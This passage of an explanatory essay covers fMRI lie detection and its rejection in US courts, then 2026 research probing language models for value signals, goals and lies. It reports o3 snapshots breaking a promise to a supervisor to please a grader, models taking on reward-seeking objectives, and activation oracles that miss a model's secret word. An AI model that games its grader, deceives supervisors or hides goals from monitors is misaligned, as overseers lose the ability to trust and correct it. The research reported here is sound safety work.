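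Researchers have tested less thoroughly whether decoders keep working over time. Implant decoders get worse within days as the recorded signals drift, but fMRI studies often finish in a single session, and Uithol and colleagues' experiment took only about 40 minutes. Tang and Huth's 2026 models worked on data from several sessions and three scanners, so at least some patterns for word meanings are stable. But this is weak evidence about intentions, which people revise, or values, which can change after a meal.

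### Did the state change, or only what came with it?

A decoder may fail in a new context because the brain encodes the state differently there, or because the decoder learned something that only accompanied the state in training. Uithol and colleagues' results fit both explanations. Their decoders still worked when the reason for the intention changed, so they had probably not just learned to recognise particular sentences. But the volunteers were also imagining the scene, and opening a carton at the kitchen table looks different from opening one in a supermarket. If the decoders had learned the imagery, they would fail in the supermarket even if the brain encoded the intention the same way in both places.

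Uithol and colleagues discuss two possibilities. The intention may have a common core that fMRI missed, perhaps because the parts that change with context obscured it or combined with it in a way a linear decoder can't separate. Or there may be no common core, and the brain may assemble the intention anew for each situation. They think their Bayes factors somewhat favour the second possibility, but factors of 0.45 to 0.74 are too close to 1 to provide much evidence.

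A better test would train a decoder on many contexts and try it on one it had never seen. A decoder trained in a single context can use any signal that reliably accompanies what it is meant to detect there, even if the two don't occur together elsewhere. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* offers this as one reason why decoders trained on either pictures or text always do worse on the other. Training on many contexts makes signals that are unreliable across them less useful. Uithol and colleagues had only two contexts, so they could not train on several and test on another.

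Even when a decoder works in a new context, the reason for its success would need checking. A reviewer of *Modality-Agnostic Decoding of Vision and Language from fMRI* pointed out that people may picture what they read and silently name what they see. A decoder could then transfer between text and pictures by detecting the imagery or the inner speech, even if the brain has no abstract code that covers both.

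The two explanations call for different remedies. If the decoder learned something that accompanied the state rather than the state itself, researchers may be able to fix it with more varied training data from contexts they can already study. If the state has a different pattern in the new context, they need some data from that context in which they know the state. For a new person, such data is easy to get by showing both people the same film, because the film largely determines what they perceive and so lets researchers match their patterns. No comparable stimulus determines what people intend, so to align the patterns in a new context, an observer would already have to know what the person intended there on at least some occasions.

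## Brain-scan lie detection and why courts rejected it

A defendant in court is hard for a decoder to read because he is a new person in a new context, and often nobody else knows for certain whether he is telling the truth. Two American companies, No Lie MRI and Cephos, nevertheless began selling lie detection by fMRI in 2006. *Functional MRI-based lie detection* (Farah and colleagues, 2014) reports that No Lie MRI recommended its service for uses ranging from insurance fraud to "risk reduction in dating". Judges refused to admit such scans as evidence in at least three US cases between 2010 and 2012.

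### Why a lie might be visible

The polygraph, the traditional lie detector, records signs of arousal such as heart rate, breathing and sweating. Honest people can be nervous too, so researchers wanted a sign of deception itself. *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* (2024) sets out the usual theory that the truth is the natural answer, so a liar has to suppress it and also keep two versions of events in mind. Both tasks should take extra mental control, which depends heavily on the prefrontal cortex, and a scanner might detect the effort.

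Kozel, Laken and colleagues (2009), in *Replication of Functional MRI Detection of Deception*, tested fMRI lie detection with a mock theft. Volunteers took either a ring or a watch from a drawer and hid it in a locker. In the scanner, they answered questions about the ring, the watch and neutral matters, and denied having taken either object. They expected an extra $50 if they could fool an investigator. For each volunteer, the researchers compared activity in three brain regions during the ring questions and the watch questions with activity during the neutral ones. They concluded that the volunteer had taken whichever object's questions activated more voxels.

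This method was right for 93% of the 30 people whose data the researchers had used to design it, but that result is circular. It also transferred well to new people, and was right for 90% of 31 people at the same site and 25 of 29 (86%) at a second site with a different scanner. But the researchers knew that everyone had taken exactly one of two objects and would lie about it. The method only had to choose between the two, which guessing gets right half the time, and it could never conclude that someone was telling the truth about both.

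Kozel, Johnson and colleagues (2009) added innocent participants in *Functional MRI Detection of Deception After Committing a Mock Sabotage Crime*. Some volunteers damaged and stole CDs containing incriminating video, others did not, and everyone denied the sabotage. Participants also took the ring-and-watch test, which worked for 25 of 36 people, and the researchers reported the sabotage results only for those 25. They reached a conclusion about 24 of them, using the scans to correctly identify all nine saboteurs but clearing only five of the 15 innocent people.

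Catching nine out of nine is less impressive than it sounds, because the method called 19 of the 24 people liars. If it had picked those 19 at random, all nine saboteurs would still have been among them about 7% of the time:

$$\binom{15}{5}\Big/\binom{24}{5} = \frac{3003}{42504} \approx 0.07$$

Farah and colleagues pooled 23 studies that compared lies with truthful answers. Several regions, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, the parietal cortex and the anterior insula, were more active during lies in more studies than chance would explain. No region was active in all or nearly all of the studies. A minority of the studies tried to classify individuals, with accuracy ranging from 69% to 100%. Only two analyses tried to classify single answers, with 78% and 88% accuracy. Both used the same data, in which lies and truthful answers required different button presses and one press was much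 rarer, so the decoders might have detected the rare press rather than the lies.

### What else could produce the same activity

In most of these experiments, people lied about an item they had also chosen, handled and remembered. Hakun and colleagues tested the effect of choosing without lying by asking three people to pick a number and then look at a series of numbers without responding. All three showed more prefrontal and parietal activity for the number they had picked, as they did when they lied about it, possibly just because that number stood out.

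Gamer and colleagues had volunteers memorise a banknote and a playing card, then press a button whenever any item appeared, so they never had to lie. The memorised items still produced more activity than the other items in the same prefrontal and insular areas that earlier studies had linked to lying. A detector that relies on this activity could incriminate an honest witness who remembers the murder weapon because she found it.

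Even a perfect measure of mental effort could not reliably detect lies. Farah and colleagues point out that a liar may have rehearsed her story until it is easy to tell, while an honest person may struggle to describe something horrible. In one early study, memorised lies produced less activity than unpractised ones in every deception-related region except one linked to memory retrieval. Fatigue can also interfere. Kozel and colleagues suggest it as one reason the ring-and-watch test did worse in the sabotage study, where people took it after another round of questioning. Uncooperative subjects can also sharply lower a test's accuracy.

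It is also unclear whether the volunteers were lying at all. They gave false answers because a researcher had told them to, and the researcher knew the answers were false. The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher calls this an "instructed falsehood" (quoted in Matte, 2013, *fMRI Lie Detection Validity and Admissibility as Evidence in Court*). She adds that a real suspect will probably be extremely anxious whether or not he is guilty. A decoder trained on these volunteers may have learned to detect the brain activity involved in following an instruction to lie, which is of little use with someone who lies on his own initiative.

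Better decoding methods don't remove these problems. In *Distinguishing deception from its confounds* (2024), Lee, Niu and colleagues trained a decoder on people who had a motive to deceive another player in a game. The decoder also predicted behaviour in a control task that involved no deception, so much of its apparent success came from other processes. They then trained a decoder to predict deception while keeping its accuracy on the control task at chance. This is sensible, but it removes only the confounds that the control task contains. Researchers who hadn't thought of memory as a confound would not have included a control for it.

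### Lies that nobody ordered

The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection* (2016) describes how Joshua Greene and Joseph Paxton studied real dishonesty in 2009. They told participants that the experiment was about psychic powers and had them predict coin flips for money. On some trials participants recorded their predictions in advance, and on others they only reported afterwards whether they had been right, so they could cheat. The researchers identified probable cheats by their implausibly high success rates.

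In the dishonest group, prefrontal activity rose when people decided to lie. It rose even more when they had the chance to lie but admitted they had lost. Honest participants showed no significant effect when they told the truth. So extra prefrontal activity could mean someone was lying, or that a habitual cheat was resisting the temptation to lie.

Later work supports this reading. *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty* discusses an experiment by Speer and colleagues on the inferior frontal gyrus, a prefrontal area involved in holding back responses. Higher activity there was associated with less cheating among frequent cheats but more cheating among usually honest people. *Different Neural Mechanisms Underlie Non-habitual Honesty and Non-habitual Cheating* concludes that people need cognitive control to depart from their habits, whether they usually cheat or act honestly.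 A lie detector that treats mental effort as a sign of lying would therefore tend to mistake a cheat's occasional honesty for a lie.

Greene and Paxton let participants lie freely, so they studied real deception but could not tell which answers were lies. Suppose a participant claims to have predicted 80 of 100 flips correctly. She would have got about 50 right by luck, so about 30 of her claims are probably lies, but nobody knows which 30. Jones and Shen (2011), in *Brain Scans as Evidence*, note that the results distinguished people who often lied from people who rarely did, but could not show when someone was lying on a particular question. Experimenters can label every answer if they tell participants when to lie, but then they may not be studying deception.

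### Three scans of Lorne Semrau

Lorne Semrau was a psychologist whose companies provided psychiatric care in nursing homes. Federal prosecutors charged him with fraud for billing public health insurance under a more expensive code than the one his psychiatrists had marked. Semrau said he had acted in good faith. To support this, his lawyer turned to Steven Laken, head of Cephos and co-author of both 2009 studies. Laken tested Semrau at no charge.

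Judge Jane Stranch's opinion in *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (2012) describes two brain scans that Semrau had on the morning of 30 December 2009, each about 16 minutes long. The first concerned the billing codes, and the second concerned separate charges for tests of involuntary movements. For each question about the charges, he followed an on-screen instruction to lie or tell the truth. Laken concluded that he was "not deceptive" about the codes but was "being deceptive" about the movement tests.

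Semrau had complained of being very tired after the second scan. Laken suggested repeating it in the evening with shorter questions, and on 12 January 2010 Semrau passed. The jury never heard about the scans. It convicted him on three counts concerning the billing codes, the topic he had passed the first time, and acquitted him of every charge about the movement tests, the topic he had at first failed. The jury may have been wrong, but its verdict gives no reason to trust the scans.

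Under cross-examination, Laken accepted that the scans could not show whether Semrau had answered any single question truthfully. They supported only a conclusion about all his answers together, and Laken could not say how many lies someone could tell and still pass. He also accepted that the scans reflected what Semrau believed when he was in the scanner, while the trial concerned his intentions years earlier. Someone who had since persuaded himself that he had done nothing wrong might pass.

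After a two-day hearing, Magistrate Judge Tu Pham recommended excluding the scans. The trial court agreed, and in 2012 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit upheld the decision on two grounds. The first was Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods. Judges consider whether a method has been tested, whether it has passed peer review, whether it has a known error rate and standards controlling its use, and whether scientists generally accept it. Pham found that fMRI lie detection had been tested and peer reviewed but failed the other two criteria. Nobody knew its error rate outside the laboratory. Semrau was 63, while the studies had tested people aged 18 to 50, and none of the studies Laken cited had rescanned people who failed a scan.

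The other ground was Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence when the risk of unfairness or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. The defence had arranged the scans without telling the prosecution, so Semrau could have kept a bad result secret. An assessment of his answers "overall" would also have been little help to a jury that had to decide dozens of separate charges.

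The retest alone could have made the evidence misleading. Suppose a test catches a liar 90% of the time, and its errors are independent between scans. A liar who takes one test has a 10% chance of passing. If he can take three and show the court only the best result, his chance rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

### Sorting out the error rates

Stranch cites several error rates from Laken's testimony and report, and they don't all measure the same thing. Readers can check some of them against the two 2009 papers.

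| Figure in the opinion | What it appears to measure | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| 71% accuracy in the sabotage study | How often the ring-and-watch test identified the stolen object | 25 of 36, or 69% (given as 71% in the replication paper) |
| 60–70% of truthful people called liars | How often innocent people failed the sabotage test | 10 of 15, or 67% |
| 6% of truthful people recognised as truthful | How often innocent people passed | 5 of 15, or 33% |
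| "100% accurate" when someone passes | How many of those who passed were innocent | 5 of 5 |

The 71% is therefore unrelated to detecting sabotage. The 6% is the strangest figure, because it contradicts both the published result and the 60–70% given in the same opinion. Yarkoni (2010), in *fMRI, not coming to a courtroom near you so soon after all*, quotes a different version from Pham's earlier report. In that version, Laken claims that when someone who says he is telling the truth fails the test, the result is accurate only 6% of the time. That would be the share of people failing the test who are really lying, which does not directly show how many truthful people pass.

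This version could be consistent with the published results, but only on the odd assumption that about 4% of everyone tested is lying. At that rate, if the test catches every liar and fails two-thirds of honest people, 6% of those who fail are liars. In the sabotage study, nine of the 19 people who failed (47%) were guilty. Yarkoni notes that lying is probably fairly common among people accused of serious fraud. If half of them lied, 60% of those who failed would be liars. So the 6% figure was a poor reason to dismiss Semrau's failed scan. Peter Imrey, a statistician who testified for the government, rejected the figure as mathematically incorrect.

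The "100%" figure is no more reliable, because catching nine saboteurs out of nine is statistically compatible with a test that catches only 66% of liars in the long run. Such a test would pass about a third of liars, and the test in the study passed a third of innocent people, so passing it would be no evidence of honesty. Kozel and colleagues concluded that the method could help to rule a suspect out but not to rule one in. Their sample was too small to establish that it could help to rule suspects out.

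*More on Semrau* (2012), a legal commentary, says the court's opinion could have been clearer about which error rate applied to what, but credits the court with recognising that such a test needs two. Sensitivity is the share of liars that a test catches, and specificity is the share of truthful people that it clears. Both matter because a test that called everyone a liar would have perfect sensitivity but clear no truthful people.

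### When liars are rare

Even a test with high sensitivity and specificity can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose both are 90%, and an agency screens 10,000 employees, of whom 1%, or 100 people, are lying. The test flags 90 of the liars. It also flags 10% of the 9,900 honest employees, which is 990 people. The share of flagged people who are lying is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 990} \approx 8\%$$

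The other 92% are honest. This is Bayes' rule again, with the share of liars as the starting probability. The same test would look much better in a group where lying is common:

| Share of people lying | Flagged people who are lying | Cleared people who are honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |

The last row represents an experiment in which half the answers are lies, and the first roughly represents an agency screening its staff for spies. In the first row, the agency would need a specificity of about 99.1% for even half of the employees it flags to be liars.

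Farah and colleagues calculate a worse case using the error rates from the sabotage study. If one person out of 101 is lying, a test that catches every liar but also flags 67% of honest people will flag 68 people, only one of whom is lying.

Testing the flagged employees again would help if the errors were independent. In the example with 10,000 employees, a second test would flag 81 of the 90 liars and 99 of the 990 honest people, raising the share of liars among those flagged to 45%. But if an honest employee failed because the question reminded her of something painful, she will probably fail again for the same reason. The same arithmetic applies to any detector of a rare event, including one that looks for lies in a language model's activations.

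### Other rulings

The first attempt to use brain-scan lie detection as evidence was in a New York employment case, *Wilson v. Corestaff Services*, in May 2010. One side wanted Laken to support a witness's credibility. The judge ruled that credibility was for the jury to assess, and added that scientists did not accept the method as reliable.

In *Maryland v. Smith*, Gary Smith faced a retrial for second-degree murder and offered a scan from No Lie MRI as evidence that he was telling the truth. Maryland used the older Frye standard, which depends on whether the relevant scientists generally accept a method. Judge Eric Johnson excluded the scan in August 2012 because scientists did not generally accept the method. Two of Farah's co-authors, Elizabeth Phelps and Anthony Wagner, were among the experts who disagreed with the company's experts.

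Courts have sometimes been more receptive to electrical recordings from the scalp. Jones and Shen report that an Iowa judge admitted evidence from brain fingerprinting, and that in 2008 an Indian court convicted a woman of murder in a case that used another electrical test. Farah and colleagues knew of no peer-reviewed studies of the Indian method. In 2010 India's Supreme Court ruled that compulsory tests of this kind violate the rights to silence and privacy. That objection would apply even if the tests were perfectly accurate.

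### Could trials supply the missing error rates?

Defenders of the technology reply that researchers should measure its unknown error rates. Langleben and Moriarty (2012) argue that this is the critical step towards practical use, and call for impartial trials sponsored by government agencies. Daniel Langleben has an interest in the outcome, since No Lie MRI used a method that he and his colleagues had developed, but the proposal is reasonable. Pham wrote that further testing and scientific acceptance might make the method admissible even if nobody could measure its error rate in real cases.

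A court also has to compare the scan with the usual alternative, which Jones and Shen observe is a group of untrained jurors watching a witness. In experiments, people are barely better than chance at spotting liars, so even a mediocre scanner could be an improvement. But experiments in which people judge only a stranger's manner probably underestimate jurors, who also hear the other evidence. A scan would have to add something to everything else the jury knows.

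*More on Semrau* makes a good case that laboratory trials can be enough for some methods. A fingerprint has the same pattern at a burglary as in a laboratory, so experiments with volunteers can show that prints carry useful information. But brain activity during a lie may well change when the liar is facing prison. Without an accepted theory of how that activity arises, nobody can say how well laboratory results apply to real cases.

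In 2016, researchers published a blinded, controlled comparison of fMRI with the polygraph. It involved only 28 people, each hiding a number they had written on a slip of paper, so it could not establish how often an innocent suspect would fail the test. The same year, the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience reported that few studies had measured sensitivity and specificity, and that most scientists, including many who had reported high accuracy in the laboratory, thought fMRI lie detection was not ready for court.

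In a study of real suspects, it would be hard to find out who was lying, a problem Laken raised at the hearing. Yarkoni proposes scanning many defendants and checking whether the scans predict who is found guilty. This would be far more realistic than an experiment with a stolen ring, but juries make mistakes. If their verdicts are the standard, a scan that correctly contradicts a mistaken jury will count as an error, so the study could not show that the scanner was better than the jury.

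## Value and goal signals inside trained AI systems

Researchers who train a goal into a language model can check whether they have identified it correctly, which gives them an advantage over a court judging a defendant's intentions. In 2026, several groups looked for value and goal signals inside language models, and some trained models for the purpose.

### Units that predict a correct answer

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for counterparts to the value signals that neuroscientists have found in brains. They defined the value of a partly written answer as the chance that the model will go on to get the question right:

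$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid s_t\,]$$

Here $s_t$ is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and $r$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the model would answer correctly in seven out of ten attempts from that point, $V$ is 0.7.

Xu and colleagues trained a small probe to estimate this value from the activations in one layer. Training moved the probe's estimate at each token towards its estimate at the next token, and its last estimate towards the actual result. They ranked the layer's units by the size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked ones. With less than 1% of the units left, the probe still predicted success about as well as before. They call the remaining units "value neurons". The removed units may contain the same information, since the probe's accuracy without them doesn't show that they are uninformative.

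Before the model had written anything, the value neurons' predictions were modestly accurate, with an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for the smallest model it predicted better than the value neurons on both sets. The models' stated confidence gave 0.52. In a separate test at the end of the answer, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

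The researchers also identified "dopamine neurons", whose activity tracks prediction errors. They measured these errors by having the model finish its answer several times from the end of each paragraph. If three in ten attempts started before a paragraph succeed, and eight in ten started after it do, that paragraph's error is +0.5. The correlation between the probe's output and the measured errors averaged only 0.28 across the layers of one model, even though the researchers kept only paragraphs with errors larger than 0.3.

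This weak signal still improved accuracy. When the researchers generated four candidates for each paragraph and kept the one with the highest probe score, three models solved an average of 72.3% of maths problems, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) had already reported learning from prediction errors in a larger model, Llama 3 70B.

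### Switching the units off

To find out whether a model needs its value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them to zero in the second layer of a small Qwen model. Its score on a set of maths problems called MATH500 fell from 75.2% to 37.0%. Zeroing a random 1% of units in that layer left the score at 77.0%. The model's ability to recall facts barely changed:

| Test | Normal accuracy | Value neurons off |
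|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC (science questions) | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions (factual recall) | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that the units may be specifically related to reward, but general damage could produce a similar pattern because long answers offer more chances to go wrong. If the damage made each step of reasoning fail 5% of the time, a 14-step answer would avoid such a failure with probability $0.95^{14} \approx 0.49$, which would lower the MATH500 score to about 37%. A one-step factual answer would avoid it 95% of the time, so PopQA accuracy would fall only from 42.6% to about 40.5%.

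The value neurons seem unusually important. In the third layer, zeroing them cut the MATH500 score to 13.6%, while zeroing units chosen by Wanda, a standard measure of importance, cut it to 48.2%. Zeroing the value neurons in the fifth layer cut the score to 1.2%. However, a unit can be essential for maths without representing the chance of success.

The researchers describe these experiments as preliminary. They don't know whether probes trained on different sets of answers would select the same units, or how much the selected units overlap with those that have large activations. They have not tested models with more than 32 billion parameters, or tasks where correctness is hard to score, such as open-ended writing. They use the names "value" and "dopamine" by analogy with the roles of brain signals, and don't claim that the units work like biological neurons.

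### Seeking an outcome or avoiding it

The probe estimates the chance of a correct answer because the experimenters set $r$ to 1 for correct answers. If they had set it to 1 for answers under 100 words, the probe would have learned to predict whether an answer would be that short. A model could predict correctness without pursuing it, just as a weather forecaster can predict rain without wanting it.

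A probe for an outcome is also a probe for its opposite. Suppose the experimenters had set $r$ to 1 for *wrong* answers. The value of every partly written answer would then be $1 - V$. Xu and colleagues' probe passes the activations $x$ through a set of intermediate units $h_j$ and adds up the results, so anyone could convert it by changing a few signs:

$$\hat{V} = c + \sum_j a_j h_j(x), \qquad 1 - \hat{V} = (1 - c) + \sum_j (-a_j)\, h_j(x)$$

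If the researchers had looked for failure instead of success, the AUROC would be the same, because the scores and the labels would both reverse. They would also have found the same "value neurons", because the weights they used to rank the units, which run from the activations to the intermediate units, would not change. The prediction errors would change sign, so a dopamine neuron's peaks would mark unexpected setbacks.

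Decoding accuracy therefore can't show whether a system seeks an outcome, avoids it or is indifferent to it. The Qwen model gets most problems right, and this behaviour, rather than the probe result, is good evidence that it isn't trying to fail.

There is also reason to doubt that the signal came from training the model to seek correct answers. Xu and colleagues looked for value neurons in the original model, before the reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. About 44% of the top 1% were the same units as in the trained model, compared with about 1% expected by chance. A running estimate of how hard the question is would explain this just as well as a goal. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network.

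The right intervention could show whether a system places positive or negative value on an outcome. Suppose the system must choose between actions A and B, and the probe gives the outcome a 0.8 chance after A and a 0.3 chance after B. A researcher then edits the activations to raise the estimate for B to 0.9, changing nothing else.

| If the system | Choice before the edit | Choice after the edit |
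|---|---|---|
| seeks the outcome | A | B |
| avoids the outcome | B | A |
| ignores the outcome | either | unchanged |

Setting units to zero doesn't test this, because it destroys the estimate instead of moving it in a known direction. Xu and colleagues propose targeted steering of the value neurons as a next step.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, researchers trained several models in a maze whose symbols had no obvious good or bad associations. They extracted one pattern of activations for rewarded paths and another for punished paths. When they added the punishment pattern to the activations during unrelated tasks, the models' self-descriptions became more negative.

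The researchers conclude that the pattern belongs to an estimate of how well things are going for the model relative to its goals, and that this estimate was present before the maze training. The estimate has a sign, which a probe alone can't supply. But it doesn't identify the goals, just as knowing that two chess players are both frustrated doesn't reveal what either was trying to do.

### Reading a goal on a grid

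Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for a specific goal in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave the model a text map in which A marked its position, G the goal and # the walls. The prompt told it to reach G in as few steps as possible, and it chose one move at a time. The researchers recorded activations just before the model began to reason about each move and just after it finished.

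One probe received these activations and the coordinates of a cell, and predicted what the cell contained. Repeating this for every cell produced a map. About 70% of the cells were correct, with a maximum of 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids. The probe found 83–99% of the goals, depending on grid size, but it also labelled neighbouring cells as goals. Its best single guess was less than two steps from the true goal on average, even on 15 by 15 grids. It was much worse at finding walls than goals.

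A linear probe got only 39.1% of cells right on the 11 by 11 grids, and Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that the model encodes the map non-linearly. This is weak evidence, because a linear probe would do poorly at this task even if the code were linear. Suppose one unit stored the goal's row, $g$, perfectly. To check whether a cell in row $x$ is in the goal's row, a probe could compute $(x - g)^2$, which contains the product $xg$, and a linear probe can't multiply its inputs. When the task was to predict the distance to the goal, which requires no comparison with a cell's coordinates, linear and non-linear probes did about equally well, with an average error of about three steps.

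Another decoder was used to predict the model's next ten moves. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time from activations before reasoning and 66.5% from activations after, compared with 25% for random guessing. But for sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before reasoning predicted the whole sequence better. The map's accuracy also fell after reasoning, from about 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations away from the layout of the grid and towards the next move. An observer who read only the activations from after reasoning would therefore learn less about where the model was heading.

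The researchers took precautions against the decoder solving the maze itself. It had to output all ten moves at once, so it could not build each guess on the last. They also compared decoders of three sizes, and the largest was not consistently the best. But their baseline for long plans, random guessing among four directions, was very low. The decoder predicted the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Someone who knew only that the goal was down and to the right could guess between those two moves and match a five-move path made up of them 3.1% of the time. A comparison with randomised copies of the network, like the one for BERT, would also help.

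It is unclear whether the model uses the map that the probe reads. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the model's position was different. Replacing them in a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Replacing them in every layer did change it, but only when the replaced activations were at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the answer. This shows that the model responds to the grid, which was already clear from its behaviour.

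The decoded map helped explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one, so the model may have been moving toward the goal using an inaccurate internal map. But overall, about 87% of its moves were right on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded one, so the decoder evidently missed some of the model's information about the grid.

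### Is a goal in the prompt the system's own?

GPT-OSS-20B headed for G because it was prompted to. Reaching G counts as a goal in the sense that it predicts the model's moves in new situations. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to performance, and when a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached G every time.

But a goal like this lasts only as long as the prompt. To verify a model's goals, an observer would also need to know what the model would do under other prompts, and which instructions it would refuse or ignore without saying so.

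Decoding the position of G doesn't provide this. A model told to avoid G would also need to know where G was, so the same probe would probably work just as well. Researchers could check this by giving the model both instructions on the same grids.

The model's mistakes may be more revealing. When the grid contained a key but no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that training had taught the model to associate keys with progress in games. If so, this is a small example of a tendency that the user didn't ask for. But the prompt also explained how keys worked and told the model to collect one before trying to open a door, so the tendency could have come from the instructions. Running the task without those instructions would help to show which explanation is right.

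### Goals that researchers train into a model

To test whether a method can find a goal that isn't in the prompt, researchers need a model whose trained goal they already know. In an audit for hidden objectives, they train a goal into a model, which gives them the ground truth that studies of real suspects lacked, and then see whether an auditor can discover the goal.

In work on auditing AI models, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained models to hold beliefs about which answers reward models, the automated judges used in training, score highly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained models then behaved in line with those beliefs. So a model can acquire something like an objective from information about how its answers are scored, even if nobody instructs it to seek high scores.

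An auditor could look for such an objective with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary English about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues introduced these oracles in 2025. They are more flexible than a probe because the auditor doesn't have to decide in advance which variable to look for.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found a serious weakness. They trained copies of a model called Qwen3-8B to play a game in which each copy had a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", and gave clues without saying it. They then asked three kinds of oracle to name the word from the copy's activations. With copies trained only on the game, the results were:

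| Oracle trained on activations from | Exact word named |
|---|---|
| the original model, with no secret | 94% |
| a copy with a different secret word | 71% |
| a copy with the same secret word | 35% |

The oracle with the most relevant training therefore performed worst. This weakness was specific to the word. When a copy had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, an oracle trained on a "leaf" copy gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. With copies trained to refuse all requests for the secret, every oracle did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

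The information had apparently reached the oracle, because a linear probe on the oracle's activations could still identify the secret word far more often than chance, and removing the oracle's extra training from its middle layers made it more likely to name the word. However, Bersia and Gaintseva point out that their probes on the game-playing copies might be detecting which copy the activations came from rather than the word itself, and the same could be true of the probe on the oracle.

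The oracle probably has this blind spot because the secret word was present throughout its training but was never the answer to a question. A constant signal can't help predict answers that vary, so the oracle may have learned to ignore it. Oracles might miss a model's goals for the same reason, since a goal that the model always has would also be constant. But a secret word is much simpler than a goal, and nobody has shown that oracles develop the same blind spot for goals.

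### Changing what the model believes

Højmark and colleagues tested, without reading activations, whether models trained by reinforcement learning come to pursue the approval of the grader, the automated process that scores their work. A model that does what the grader rewards behaves the same as one that does what its developers want as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers made the grader's rewards conflict with the developers' wishes.

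They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of a model on them. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards some feature $f$ and developers who prefer the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. If $R$ is how often each copy's work shows the feature, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f) - R(\text{developers want } f)$$

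A positive gap means the model follows the grader rather than the developers, and a negative gap means the opposite. The method is much like the intervention in the example with actions A and B, except that the researchers change a belief through training instead of editing an activation.

Describing only one party's preference didn't work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Stating opposite preferences for two parties blocks this inference.

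Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified the party each model was trained to please every time. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader when the two conflicted. The researchers blame weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader and the training had moved it towards the user. That is plausible, but it also means that a model's goals may differ from the ones it was trained to have.

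They then applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and could finish the job only by breaking the promise. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described a grader that rewards honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. For an early snapshot, the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points.

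A general increase in the late snapshot's responsiveness to the documents is an unlikely explanation. In tests of coding style, the gap grew mainly when the grader was one of the two parties, and changed little in conflicts between users, developers and European law.

The method shows clearly whose preferences influence a model's choices, but only for the kind of task tested. Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given setting, and say that a model could seek reward in programming tasks but not in ordinary chat. The gap also cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. Those two models would behave very differently once the grader no longer had power over them.

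Reading activations could complement this approach, because a grader may influence a model that never mentions it. Højmark and colleagues cite reports by Anthropic that a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, steering against the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This would be expected if the model was using the representation to earn reward, but the steering could also have lowered the reward simply by disrupting the model's work.

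## Lie detectors built on the internal activity of language models

With a reliable lie detector, an observer could ask a model about its goals instead of searching for them in its activations. Several groups have trained probes to detect when a model is lying.

### When a false statement is a lie

A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia may be lying or simply wrong. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition, under which a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false. Its belief is whatever it asserts consistently when it is under no pressure to lie. In practice, researchers ask a question plainly and keep the question if the model answers correctly. If the model then answers wrongly when a prompt tells it to mislead the user, they count that answer as a lie.

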